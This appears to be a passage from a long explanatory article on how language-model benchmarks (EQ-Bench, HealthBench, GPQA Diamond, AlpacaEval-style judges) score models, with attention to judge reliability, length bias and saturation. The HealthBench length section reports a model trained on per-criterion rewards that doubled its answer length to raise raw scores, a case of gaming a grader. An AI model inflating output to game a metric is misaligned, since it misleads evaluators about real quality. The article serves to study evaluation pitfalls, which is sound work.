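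AttuneBench also includes a conventional judge. Each tested model drafts a response at every turn, and Mistral Large rates the draft for quality. These ratings correlate only weakly with every other measure, at 0.248 or less. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that the judge rates the surface of a response. The weak correlations are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because the other measures concern a model's predictions, and a model might write well without predicting well.

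The choice of judge further weakens this part of the evidence. Mistral Large, the judge, also took the test itself, which meant predicting how well each participant thought the chat model had suited them. It was right 24.5% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Since it couldn't tell whether a conversation suited someone, it isn't a good guide to the quality of a reply.

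The preference results have limits too. Participants had written one of the three responses and may have liked it partly for that reason, which a model couldn't be expected to share. There were only 11 participants, all native English speakers in the US, so the results may not hold for other groups. AttuneBench also didn't test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, EQ-Bench 3's standard judge, but several newer models from Anthropic and its competitors did little better than chance, so there is no good reason to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would do well.

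If a training method raises a model's EQ-Bench 3 score, that is reasonable evidence that language models rate the new responses as more perceptive. Finding out whether users feel better understood requires asking them.

### Simulated people

EQ-Bench 4, released in 2026, replaces the pre-written lines with simulated people who respond to what the model writes. Conversations last 16 turns, and three judges grade them instead of one. A bad reply can now affect the rest of the conversation, and each judge has less influence on the score. The simulated person is still a language model, though, so its reactions may differ from a real person's in the same way a judge's can.

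The change could also alter which training methods look successful. The CARE researchers also used SentientBench, another test with simulated users. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, RLVER raised the untrained model's SentientBench score from 9.1 to 46.5, but its EQ-Bench 3 score only from 42.5 to 44.2. KARDIA-R1 raised the SentientBench score to 25.5 but lowered the EQ-Bench 3 score to 28.8.

RLVER's training used emotional feedback from the same kind of simulated user, so practice probably explains part of its gain. Fixed scripts may also fail to measure a real improvement in keeping a long conversation going. A researcher could distinguish these two explanations by testing the model with simulated users that weren't used in its training, and then with people.

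## Scoring health answers with HealthBench

Physicians wrote the criteria for a good response in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, whereas EQ-Bench 3 leaves a model to decide what makes a reply good. HealthBench's judge only decides whether a response meets each criterion. Physicians also graded thousands of responses, so researchers can check the judge's decisions against theirs.

### The conversations and the criteria

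OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Its 5,000 conversations are meant to be realistic, but they aren't records of real consultations. OpenAI generated some with language models, and others came from people looking for weaknesses in existing models. The conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

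Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes.

| Theme | Conversations | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Adapt its advice to local health care and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Handle ambiguous symptoms or unsettled medical knowledge |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Match the user's level of knowledge |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notice missing information and ask for it |
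| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognise an emergency and direct the user to care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Write clinical documents or work with health data |
| Response depth | 360 | Give as much detail as the user and the task need |

The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper about a Chinese medical test, reports 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion belongs to an axis, the kind of quality it measures. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria measure completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following.

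Scores for each axis can show what a training method changed. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, NAVER's KMed team (2026) trained a medical model from Google's open Gemma 4 31B. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench's hardest conversations from 23.0 to 41.9 out of 100 when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. Context awareness rose by 27 points and completeness by 24, but accuracy rose by only 9 and communication quality fell by 3. Most of the gain came from covering more and asking for missing details, and less came from better medical accuracy.

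### From criteria to a score

The judge receives the conversation, the response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. The software then calculates the score for that conversation:

score = (points for all met criteria, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

In this invented example, a man writes that his father's speech is slurred and one side of his face is drooping, and asks whether to let him sleep. The response tells him to call an ambulance and note when the symptoms began, but also suggests giving aspirin. That could be dangerous, because bleeding may be the cause of a stroke.

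| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance immediately | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Warns against giving food or drink | +5 | No | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin before a brain scan | −8 | Yes | −8 |

Meeting a negative criterion means making the mistake it describes. The response gets 10 + 7 − 8 = 9 points out of a maximum of 10 + 7 + 5 = 22, so its score is 9/22, or 41%.

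Points for good advice can offset the penalty for a serious error, which *ClinConsensus* calls compensatory scoring. A response that only told the man to call an ambulance would have scored 10/22, or 45%, barely more than the one with dangerous advice. So when harm is a concern, it helps to also count how often a model meets the negative criteria.

The overall score is the average score across all conversations. A single conversation can have a negative score, but the software raises a negative overall average to zero. This can hide progress in a weak model. If training raised the average from −0.10 to −0.02, the reported score would stay at zero. In OpenAI's published charts, GPT-4o scores exactly 0.0 on the hardest conversations, so its true average may have been lower.

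With Inspect Evals, this command runs the full test and reports the scores for each theme and axis:

`uv run inspect eval inspect_evals/healthbench --model openai/gpt-5-nano -T judge_model="openai/gpt-4.1" -T include_subset_scores=True`

It selects GPT-4.1, the original judge. After GPT-4.1 shuts down in January 2027, researchers will have to score both versions of their model with another judge.

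Grading each criterion separately with a leading model is expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that it cost about $100 per 1,000 conversations with GPT-5.5, or $500 for the full test. Google's open Gemma 4 31B cost $0.77 per 1,000 conversations when it graded up to three criteria at a time.

### The Hard and Consensus subsets

HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that models found difficult. OpenAI's o3, a leading model when the test came out, scored 32% on them, compared with 60% on the full set, so the subset leaves more room to measure improvement in a strong model. The full set is better for a small or older model, because a score near zero on Hard gives little information.

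HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which describe critical behaviours such as sending a user to emergency care when necessary. At least two physicians had to confirm that a criterion applied to a conversation, so the results depend less on one doctor's opinion. Leading models now score above 95%, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

Consensus is therefore most useful for checking that training hasn't damaged essential behaviour. Even a drop from 95.5% to 94% means a third more failures.

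A high average can also hide occasional bad responses. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third below the average. A researcher can test for this by collecting several responses to each conversation, before and after training, and comparing the worst ones.

### Checking the judge against physicians

OpenAI published 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians on whether a response met a criterion. At least two physicians graded each of the 29,511 response-criterion pairs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs.

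HealthBench measures agreement between the judge and the physicians with macro F1. The F1 score for the verdict "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that match the physicians' with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. Macro F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so both verdicts count equally.

The physicians' verdicts were "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always returned "met" would agree with them about 77% of the time. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met".

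GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, depending on the type of criterion, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians was similar. These percentages must come from a stricter measure than a simple count of matching verdicts, since physicians split on fewer than a quarter of the cases. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good as another physician at this task, but a second physician would still disagree with many of its verdicts.

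Inspect Evals includes a version of the test that compares any judge's verdicts with the physicians'. Its developers tried three small models as judges, found no significant difference between them, and kept GPT-4o mini as the default. Scores from Inspect Evals differ considerably from those in the original paper, as this comparison on 250 conversations from each set shows.

| Model | Full set: paper | Full set: GPT-4o mini | Hard: paper | Hard: GPT-4o mini | Consensus errors: paper | Consensus errors: GPT-4o mini |
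|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 8% | 19% |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 8% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 12% | 22% |

Low scores mostly rose and high scores fell. A judge that makes more random errors would produce this pattern, because its mistakes take points from good responses and give points to bad ones. Such a judge would also understate the effect of a training method. On Hard, the gap between Gemini and Claude shrank from 17 points to 4. Small samples and a newer Gemini version than the one in the paper may account for some of the change.

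Plesner and colleagues measured how well cheap judges agreed with three leading models, rather than with physicians. On difficult HealthBench conversations, Gemma 4 31B had an F1 of 0.83, while the weakest of the 12 judges they selected had 0.54. A judge should therefore not be rejected for being cheap, but its agreement needs to be checked before it is used.

### How physicians' own answers scored

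Physicians also wrote their own responses to HealthBench conversations, with and without AI.

| Who wrote the response | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
| Physicians with responses from September 2024 models | 0.31 |
| Physicians with responses from April 2025 models | 0.48 |
| April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

A short answer can be right and still miss most of a dozen criteria, so the doctors' score of 0.13 doesn't mean that they give bad advice. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a test about women's health, clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

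According to The Decoder, physicians improved on the 2024 models' responses by editing them, but their edits to the 2025 models' responses no longer raised the score. The edits may still have made those responses better in ways the rubric doesn't measure, for instance by removing an unnecessary paragraph.

### Whose idea of good care?

A response earns points only for things the rubric's writers thought of. *GAPS* (2025), a paper about a competing medical test, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without explaining why one criterion matters more than another. It also notes that the criteria have no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a related criticism, that relying on expert opinion instead of clinical guidelines may increase disagreement.

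The Consensus subset partly addresses this problem, because it uses only criteria on which several physicians agreed. Basing every criterion on guidelines wouldn't fully solve it either. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that human-written summaries such as guidelines are also a limited standard, because they are fairly coarse and often hide uncertainty and differences between patients.

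Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that unusually strict or lenient physicians caused the disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer conversations could therefore make the grading somewhat more consistent.

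The physicians disagreed most about whether a response sought enough context, differing on 30% of cases. A training method that mainly teaches a model to ask better questions may therefore make its largest gains in the area with the least physician agreement.

The physicians in these findings graded responses with the same criteria, so the findings don't show how much a model's score would change if different physicians had written the criteria. A direct test would have two groups of physicians write separate rubrics for the same conversations.

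### Why a rubric score isn't a patient outcome

Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI research neglects what happens to patients after treatment. They compare it to medical research before the 1990s, which often measured substances in the blood instead of whether patients lived longer, even though a treatment could improve blood test results without helping the patient.

Similarly, a HealthBench score measures whether a response contains what physicians wanted, but not whether a user would understand the advice, follow it or recover. More grading cannot establish this, because the users are invented. Kaul and Khurshid add that if expert opinion is the standard, it is hard to recognise when a model's answers are better than the experts'.

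Some health answers are bad regardless of the outcome. Telling someone with signs of a stroke to wait until morning, for example, is wrong even if the person survives. HealthBench can catch such errors at little expense before anyone uses the model. Researchers would have to study real patients to find out whether better scores lead to better health.

### Longer answers can meet more criteria

Most criteria give points for including something, so a model can score more by writing more. *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes an extreme case, in which the team trained its model on rubric scores in two ways, either rewarding each criterion separately or having the judge give one overall mark. Rewarding each criterion separately led to answers about twice as long and raised the raw scores. After a correction for length, though, this method scored much lower than the other on both HealthBench Hard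 and HealthBench Professional, a newer version of the test with requests from clinicians.

| Reward during training | Hard: raw | Hard: corrected | Professional: raw | Professional: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion separately | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall mark | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

The correction comes from HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI now applies it to the older versions too. A response of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 English words, keeps its score. Longer responses lose points and shorter ones gain them at the same rate:

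corrected score = raw score − penalty × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

The penalty is 1.47 points for Professional, 2.99 for the full HealthBench, 3.92 for Hard and 0.20 for Consensus. A 4,000-character response with a raw score of 60 would drop to 54.1 on Professional and 44.3 on Hard.

Some extra length is useful, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges. In *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a system for answering clinicians' questions, responses under 2,000 characters had an average rubric score of 0.47 on Professional, those from 2,000 to 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those from 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Very short responses often left out something important, but scores rose little beyond 3,000 characters. The tasks may have differed between these groups, so length may not fully explain the differences in score.

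Training on rubrics doesn't always make responses longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's answers averaged 683 tokens before training on human-written criteria and 425 after.

Like the corrections in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, this one can remove credit for useful detail. It also rewards shorter answers, with no stated minimum length. Taken literally, the formula would give 15.7 points on Hard to an empty response that met no criteria, more than the 3.8 points for the long answers in the KMed experiment. As with AlpacaEval, researchers should also report the raw score and average length, and read some responses if the length has changed a lot.

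### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, and Hicks and colleagues describe it in a paper from that year. Physicians wrote its 525 tasks, which cover consultations about patients, medical writing and research. As in the original HealthBench, the model writes the next response in a conversation, and a judge grades the response with a rubric specific to that task.

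The tasks are harder than a typical sample of clinicians' questions. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of them involve red teaming, in which physicians deliberately try to get a bad answer. OpenAI also increased the share of difficult cases 3.5-fold. The overall score therefore doesn't estimate how well a model handles everyday clinical questions.

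In the KMed results, Gemma 4 31B scored 54.1 on ordinary requests but 9.6 on red teaming before medical training and without step-by-step reasoning. Training raised these scores to 61.3 and 30.8. Most of the overall gain therefore came from resisting misleading or badly posed requests, which a single average wouldn't show.

Physicians again wrote their own answers, this time with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. They scored 43.7, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for medical staff. The physicians trailed by much less than in the original test, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the treatment of length both changed.

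OpenAI now recommends Professional for measuring progress among leading models. It believes the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where most of the remaining lost points reflect inconsistent grading rather than worse responses. It also says gains on Professional have better predicted gains on its other internal tests.

HealthBench Professional contains only clinicians' requests, so testing a training method meant to improve advice for the public still requires the original HealthBench conversations. It also has about a tenth as many items, which makes its average score less precise.

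### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI reported these scores for three of its models in September 2026. The numbers in brackets are the raw scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |

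The corrected score rose by 13 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, but by less than 2 on the original HealthBench. On the original, GPT-5.5 has the highest raw score of the three models but the lowest corrected score, because its responses were about 550 characters longer than the others'.

Older scores can be misleading for the same reason. In OpenAI's chart, the reasoning version of GPT-5 (August 2025) has raw scores of 67.2 on HealthBench and 46.2 on HealthBench Hard, both far above GPT-6 Astra's. If the penalties reflect how much extra length raises scores, both differences could be explained by GPT-5's responses being about 1,500 to 1,700 characters longer. Changes in the grading setup could also have contributed.

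Scores from other developers are even harder to compare. In November 2026, the KMed team reported raw scores of 51.5 on Hard and 59.2 on Professional for its model with reasoning turned on. Its Hard score was the highest raw score in the team's comparison, which included proprietary models, but the order changed after the length correction. The judge was GPT-5 mini, so the 51.5 can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 34.2 in OpenAI's table. Before the team's training, the Gemma model scored 23.8 on Hard and 42.0 on Professional with the same judge, so the gains over those scores are better evidence about the training method.

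## Testing scientific knowledge with GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and it is the only one of the six tests that doesn't use a judge. The questions come from GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein and colleagues at New York University published in November 2023. "Google-proof" means a web search shouldn't be enough to answer the questions.

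### How experts wrote and checked the questions

Contractors with PhD-level training wrote questions in their own fields. Two other experts in the same field then tried to answer each question, and the writer could revise it once after the first expert commented. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried to answer each question, with unrestricted web access and large bonuses for correct answers. In a post for NYU, Rein puts the total cost at about $120,000, with experts earning almost $100 an hour.

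*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders averaged more than half an hour per question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The experts got 65% right.

When an expert disagrees with the answer key, either the question is faulty or the expert made a mistake. Rein's team read the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of these cases, the expert had acknowledged making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to 74%, so up to 26% of the original questions might be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

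### How the selection changes the human scores

The main GPQA set has 448 questions. A question enters the Diamond subset if both experts got it right and most of the outsiders got it wrong. One correct expert is enough if the other made a clear mistake.

The 65% and 34% are scores on the questions before this selection, although *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, quotes them for Diamond. The same people's answers can't provide a fair human score for Diamond either, because those answers were used to choose its questions. At least two of the three outsiders got each Diamond question wrong, so the outsiders' score on it can't exceed 33%. The selection also inflates the experts' score.

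A fair comparison needs people who had no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs for this purpose, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 beat them. The widely quoted expert score of 69.7% probably comes from that experiment. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* credits it to the original paper, but the blog post *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) reports not finding it there.

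The blogger also warns against calling a model superhuman for passing 69.7%, since a biologist isn't expected to answer most of the physics questions. If each expert had answered questions from all three sciences and got everything in their own field right, a 69.7% average would mean they scored only about 55% in the other two. That estimate depends on how OpenAI divided the questions among its experts. But for each Diamond question, at least one expert answered correctly, so even a perfect score would only match a team of specialists.

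### From four options to a score

With Inspect Evals, one command runs the test:

`uv run inspect eval inspect_evals/gpqa_diamond --model openai/gpt-5-nano`

Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The software shuffles all four and labels them A to D. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes the company's procedure, which derives the order from the text of the question. A model therefore gets the answers in the same order before and after training, and a new tendency to choose B, for example, is unlikely to raise its score much.

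The prompt contains the question, the four options and an instruction to end with a line such as "Answer: C". The model normally reasons step by step before that line. A program then searches the response for this pattern and extracts the letter. Before this search, Liquid AI deletes any separately marked reasoning, where a model may mention options that it later rejects.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers usually collect several responses to each question. Inspect Evals collects four by default and Liquid AI collects five, while Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes 8 to 32 runs as usual. A model that answers correctly in three of five attempts gets 0.6 for that question in the overall average. Extra attempts can't make up for the small number of questions, so differences of a few points may still be noise.

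Some developers also report a majority-vote score, which counts only the model's most common answer to each question across many attempts. According to OpenAI, voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score to 56.1%, from an average of 50.6% on single attempts. A researcher who compared a single-attempt score from before training with a majority-vote score from afterwards could mistake the effect of voting for progress.

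The wording of the prompt matters less. Epoch AI tried several popular prompts and temperature settings with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores from repeated runs of one setup varied about as much.

The amount of reasoning can affect the score far more. Inspect Evals reports 65.2% for GPT-5.1 from a run that took two minutes, probably with little or no reasoning. In Epoch AI's runs, the same model scored 85% with medium reasoning effort and 88% with high effort. Scores from before and after training are therefore comparable only if the reasoning setting is the same.

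Researchers can check a new evaluation setup by comparing its scores with published ones. Epoch AI compared eight developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with independent runs and found differences of less than three points, none statistically significant. If a researcher's score for a model before any further training is ten points below the published one, the cause is more likely a setting or a bug than an exaggerated claim.

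### When the program can't find a letter

The software usually counts a response without a readable letter as wrong. A model that can answer the question correctly may therefore be marked wrong because it ran out of space or wrote its answer in an unexpected form, such as "The third option is correct".

*The Metanym Game*, a 2026 paper about another test, gives an extreme example of cut-off responses lowering a score. With responses limited to 2,048 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 82 of 198 questions right, or 41%. The software found no answer letter in 103 responses, mostly because the limit had cut them off. The model got 86% of the other 95 right. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61% overall, with 50 unreadable responses, but got 82% of the readable ones right.

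The researchers raised the token limit to 8,192 and reran only the questions with unreadable responses. Each model still had 13 unreadable responses, which could lower its score by up to 6.6 points.

Training that lengthens a model's reasoning can cause the same problem. Suppose a model answers 100 of the 198 questions correctly before training, for a score of 50.5%. Training changes only the length of its reasoning, but 20 responses now hit the limit, and 10 of them would otherwise have been correct. The score falls to 90 out of 198, or 45.5%, although the model's scientific knowledge is unchanged.

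Counting the unreadable responses reveals the problem, but excluding them doesn't fully solve it. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so the remaining responses would cover an easier set of questions. Raising the length limit and running both versions again is better.

Companies that host open models can introduce similar errors. Epoch AI found that some returned empty responses or cut them off before the advertised token limit. The large version of gpt-oss needed more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run, more than several hosts allowed. Researchers comparing two versions of a model should therefore run both on the same host or on their own hardware.

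### What a fixed answer key adds

Confidence, warmth and attractive formatting earn nothing in GPQA Diamond, so the test can reveal a loss that the judged tests miss.

In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to imitate 26,194 high-quality answers about writing, chat, health and science.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
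| HealthBench | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.6 | 39.9 |

All three judged scores rose, while the GPQA Diamond score fell by almost 13 points. Without the GPQA Diamond result, the training would have looked like a clear success.

RuscaRL, another method in the same paper, gave a similar result within science. It raised the model's score from 68.3 to 74.1 on ResearchQA, which uses a rubric to grade long answers to research questions, but lowered its GPQA Diamond score from 52.6 to 46.1. Both scores could be accurate, because explaining published research and solving a difficult problem are different skills. The model may have learned to write fuller explanations while getting worse at finding the right answer. Before concluding that a model has forgotten science, a researcher should check for unreadable responses and unusually short reasoning.

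Choosing the correct option doesn't show how well a model explains things, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly as teachers. A model can also find the answer by ruling out the other options. One of GPQA's experts noted that a solver could answer a quantum physics question this way, by checking which options met certain conditions.

The overall score also combines knowledge with reasoning, and the results by subject can help separate them. In OpenAI's 2024 figures, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics and 25 in chemistry, but by only 8 in biology. This may be because o1's longer reasoning helps most with calculations. Inspect Evals can run each subject separately, though each has far fewer questions than the full 198.

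### Leading models near the ceiling

GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, another setting of the same model second, and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 95.3%. The one-point gap between first and third is two questions, so the test can barely rank these models.

Testing organisations have largely stopped relying on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because it no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test under "Legacy Evaluations", and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated".

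Some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions have one objectively correct answer, and thinks the true figure is near the top of that range. The main risk is that an expert agreed with the answer key for the wrong reason.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a few suspicious questions. On two of them, all seven model runs chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers checked one of these two by hand, along with two other questions. They found independent evidence that the key was wrong for the first question. One of the other questions was ambiguous, and the other listed the same wrong option twice.

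*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical search for the same pattern. The search flagged 6 of 165 questions on which weak models answered almost at random while strong ones converged on an option that the key marks as wrong. The key may still be right on these questions, because the question writers designed the wrong options to be tempting. However, GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven questions, so a few errors in the key could account for much of its remaining error.

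According to LabIndex, an online catalogue of tests, Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the questions are invalid and that the ceiling is about 95%. GPT-6 Astra has already scored above that. The explanation in Rein's post is that people often make predictable mistakes, so a strong model can work out which answer the question's writer had in mind. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore reflect better guesses about the writers rather than better knowledge of science.

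Leaked answers could have the same effect. The questions are public, and Inspect Evals' documentation prints one of them in full. Epoch AI warns that models with web access can find a test's original data or copies of it, so GPQA Diamond should be run without search tools. It is harder to tell how many answers a model saw during training. The cases where all runs rejected the answer key are mild evidence against widespread memorisation, since a model that had memorised the key would have chosen its answer.

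For a before-and-after comparison, the greater danger is that test questions leak into the post-training data, because this helps only the later version. Diamond is a subset of the 448-question main GPQA set, so anyone who trains a model on the whole main set also trains it on the test.

### Small open models still have room

Most studies of training methods use much smaller models, which score far below the ceiling. Hou and colleagues' own method, RISE-RL, rewards a model for meeting rubric criteria and gives it extra help with those it often misses. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) presents POISE, which rewards answers that a program can verify in science and five other fields. OLMo-3-7B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

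| Model | Training method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RISE-RL | 42.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | POISE | 42.9 | 56.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | POISE | 40.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | RISE-RL | 52.6 | 59.6 |

The two teams' scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B differ by 0.6 points, which suggests that their setups are reasonably comparable. The larger Qwen model scores about ten points higher before training, and the training methods add between 7 and 13 points. The test can therefore still separate small models of different sizes and measure large gains from training.

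The gains measure different effects. Hou and colleagues used RISE-RL to train a separate model for each field, so its GPQA Diamond scores come from models trained on science. A researcher would have to run GPQA Diamond on the writing model to measure how training a model to write with the same method affects its scientific knowledge.

POISE's gain may also come more from better reasoning than from new knowledge. The same training raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 18.3 to 43.4, and a model learns few scientific facts directly from being rewarded for correct answers.

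Smaller differences between training methods are much less certain. On Qwen3-4B, POISE scored 56.1% and the two competing methods scored 54.5% and 54.0%. These scores equal 111, 108 and 107 correct answers out of 198, so POISE beat the next best method by three questions.

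## Checking whether the judge favours length, style, position or its own family

In the five tests other than GPQA Diamond, the judge may favour longer responses, certain styles, one position in a pair, or text from its own model family. Position bias affects a model's scores before and after training in much the same way. Length and style often change during training, so a judge's bias for either can raise the score even if the responses are no better. Self-preference can also raise it if the training data come from the judge's family.

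### Length

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer responses regardless of whether the extra text helps the reader. This bias is hard to measure because longer responses usually contain more information.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the value of a response from the amount of information in it. They assume that the quality a judge sees in a response z to an instruction x is proportional to a sum:

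Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

D is desirability, which covers traits unrelated to length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. H is information mass, the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the response a reader couldn't have predicted from the instruction. The response with the higher Q wins the comparison.

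To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions under different prompts, then compare these responses with its standard ones. A prompt that made no difference would score 50%.

The first experiment changed desirability while keeping the amount of information roughly constant. Pasting the same response three times made it much longer, but its win rate fell below 50%. Illogical, biased or toxic responses did far worse than the standard ones, and so did responses full of broad, unrelated detail. GPT-4 Turbo therefore didn't reward length alone.

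Next they changed the amount of information in the responses. Concise responses won 16.0% of comparisons and detailed ones won 65.8%. Responses to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together won 70.2%. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate from 15.5% to 29.9% without any training.

These results show that both components matter, but not that they simply add up. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the user needed the information.

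### Matching lengths with AdapAlpaca

AlpacaEval's regression corrects for length after the judge has chosen. Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which removes most of the difference in length before judging. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five baseline responses to each instruction, one for each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares each tested response with the baseline in the same range, so a 350-word response is compared with a baseline of 200 to 400 words.

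Hu and colleagues used both methods on Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

| Model size | AlpacaEval win rate | AdapAlpaca win rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6 → 8.3 | 5.8 → 9.0 | 204 → 283 |
| 13B | 4.4 → 10.8 | 8.1 → 13.2 | 193 → 277 |
| 70B | 7.3 → 15.7 | 10.9 → 17.9 | 184 → 267 |

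DPO made the responses about 40% longer. It still raised win rates at matched lengths, but by less than in AlpacaEval's raw scores. The 7B model gained about 154 Elo points on AlpacaEval and 82 on the length-matched AdapAlpaca, while the 70B model gained about 148 and 100.

People also voted on GPT-4 Turbo's responses, against both the ordinary baseline and the length-matched one.

| Prompt | Ordinary baseline: people | Ordinary baseline: judge | Ordinary baseline: judge, length-controlled | Matched baseline: people | Matched baseline: judge |
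|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen if responses were equally long. It differs from people's votes at matched lengths by about 6, 2 and 10 points, while AdapAlpaca differs by about one point. Hu and colleagues argue that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it differs from people's votes by up to 24 points, but that comparison is unfair because those people voted on responses of unequal length.

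Matching responses by length has its own weaknesses. A model that has to write 900 words about a simple question may pad its response, which makes the baseline easier to beat. The length ranges are also wide enough that a 390-word response can be compared with a 210-word one.

### Is a taste for length an error?

In Hu and colleagues' study, people chose the concise responses even less often than the judge did, so a judge that ignored length would have predicted people's votes badly.

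Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar preference for longer responses among users of the company's chat application. During ordinary conversations, the application sometimes shows users two responses from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. Responses that were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while those that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

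These figures come from observed votes, not an experiment, so part of the difference may be because better models write more. The users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor it left out of its analysis could explain the pattern. A judge shouldn't reward slow loading, even if that helped to predict votes.

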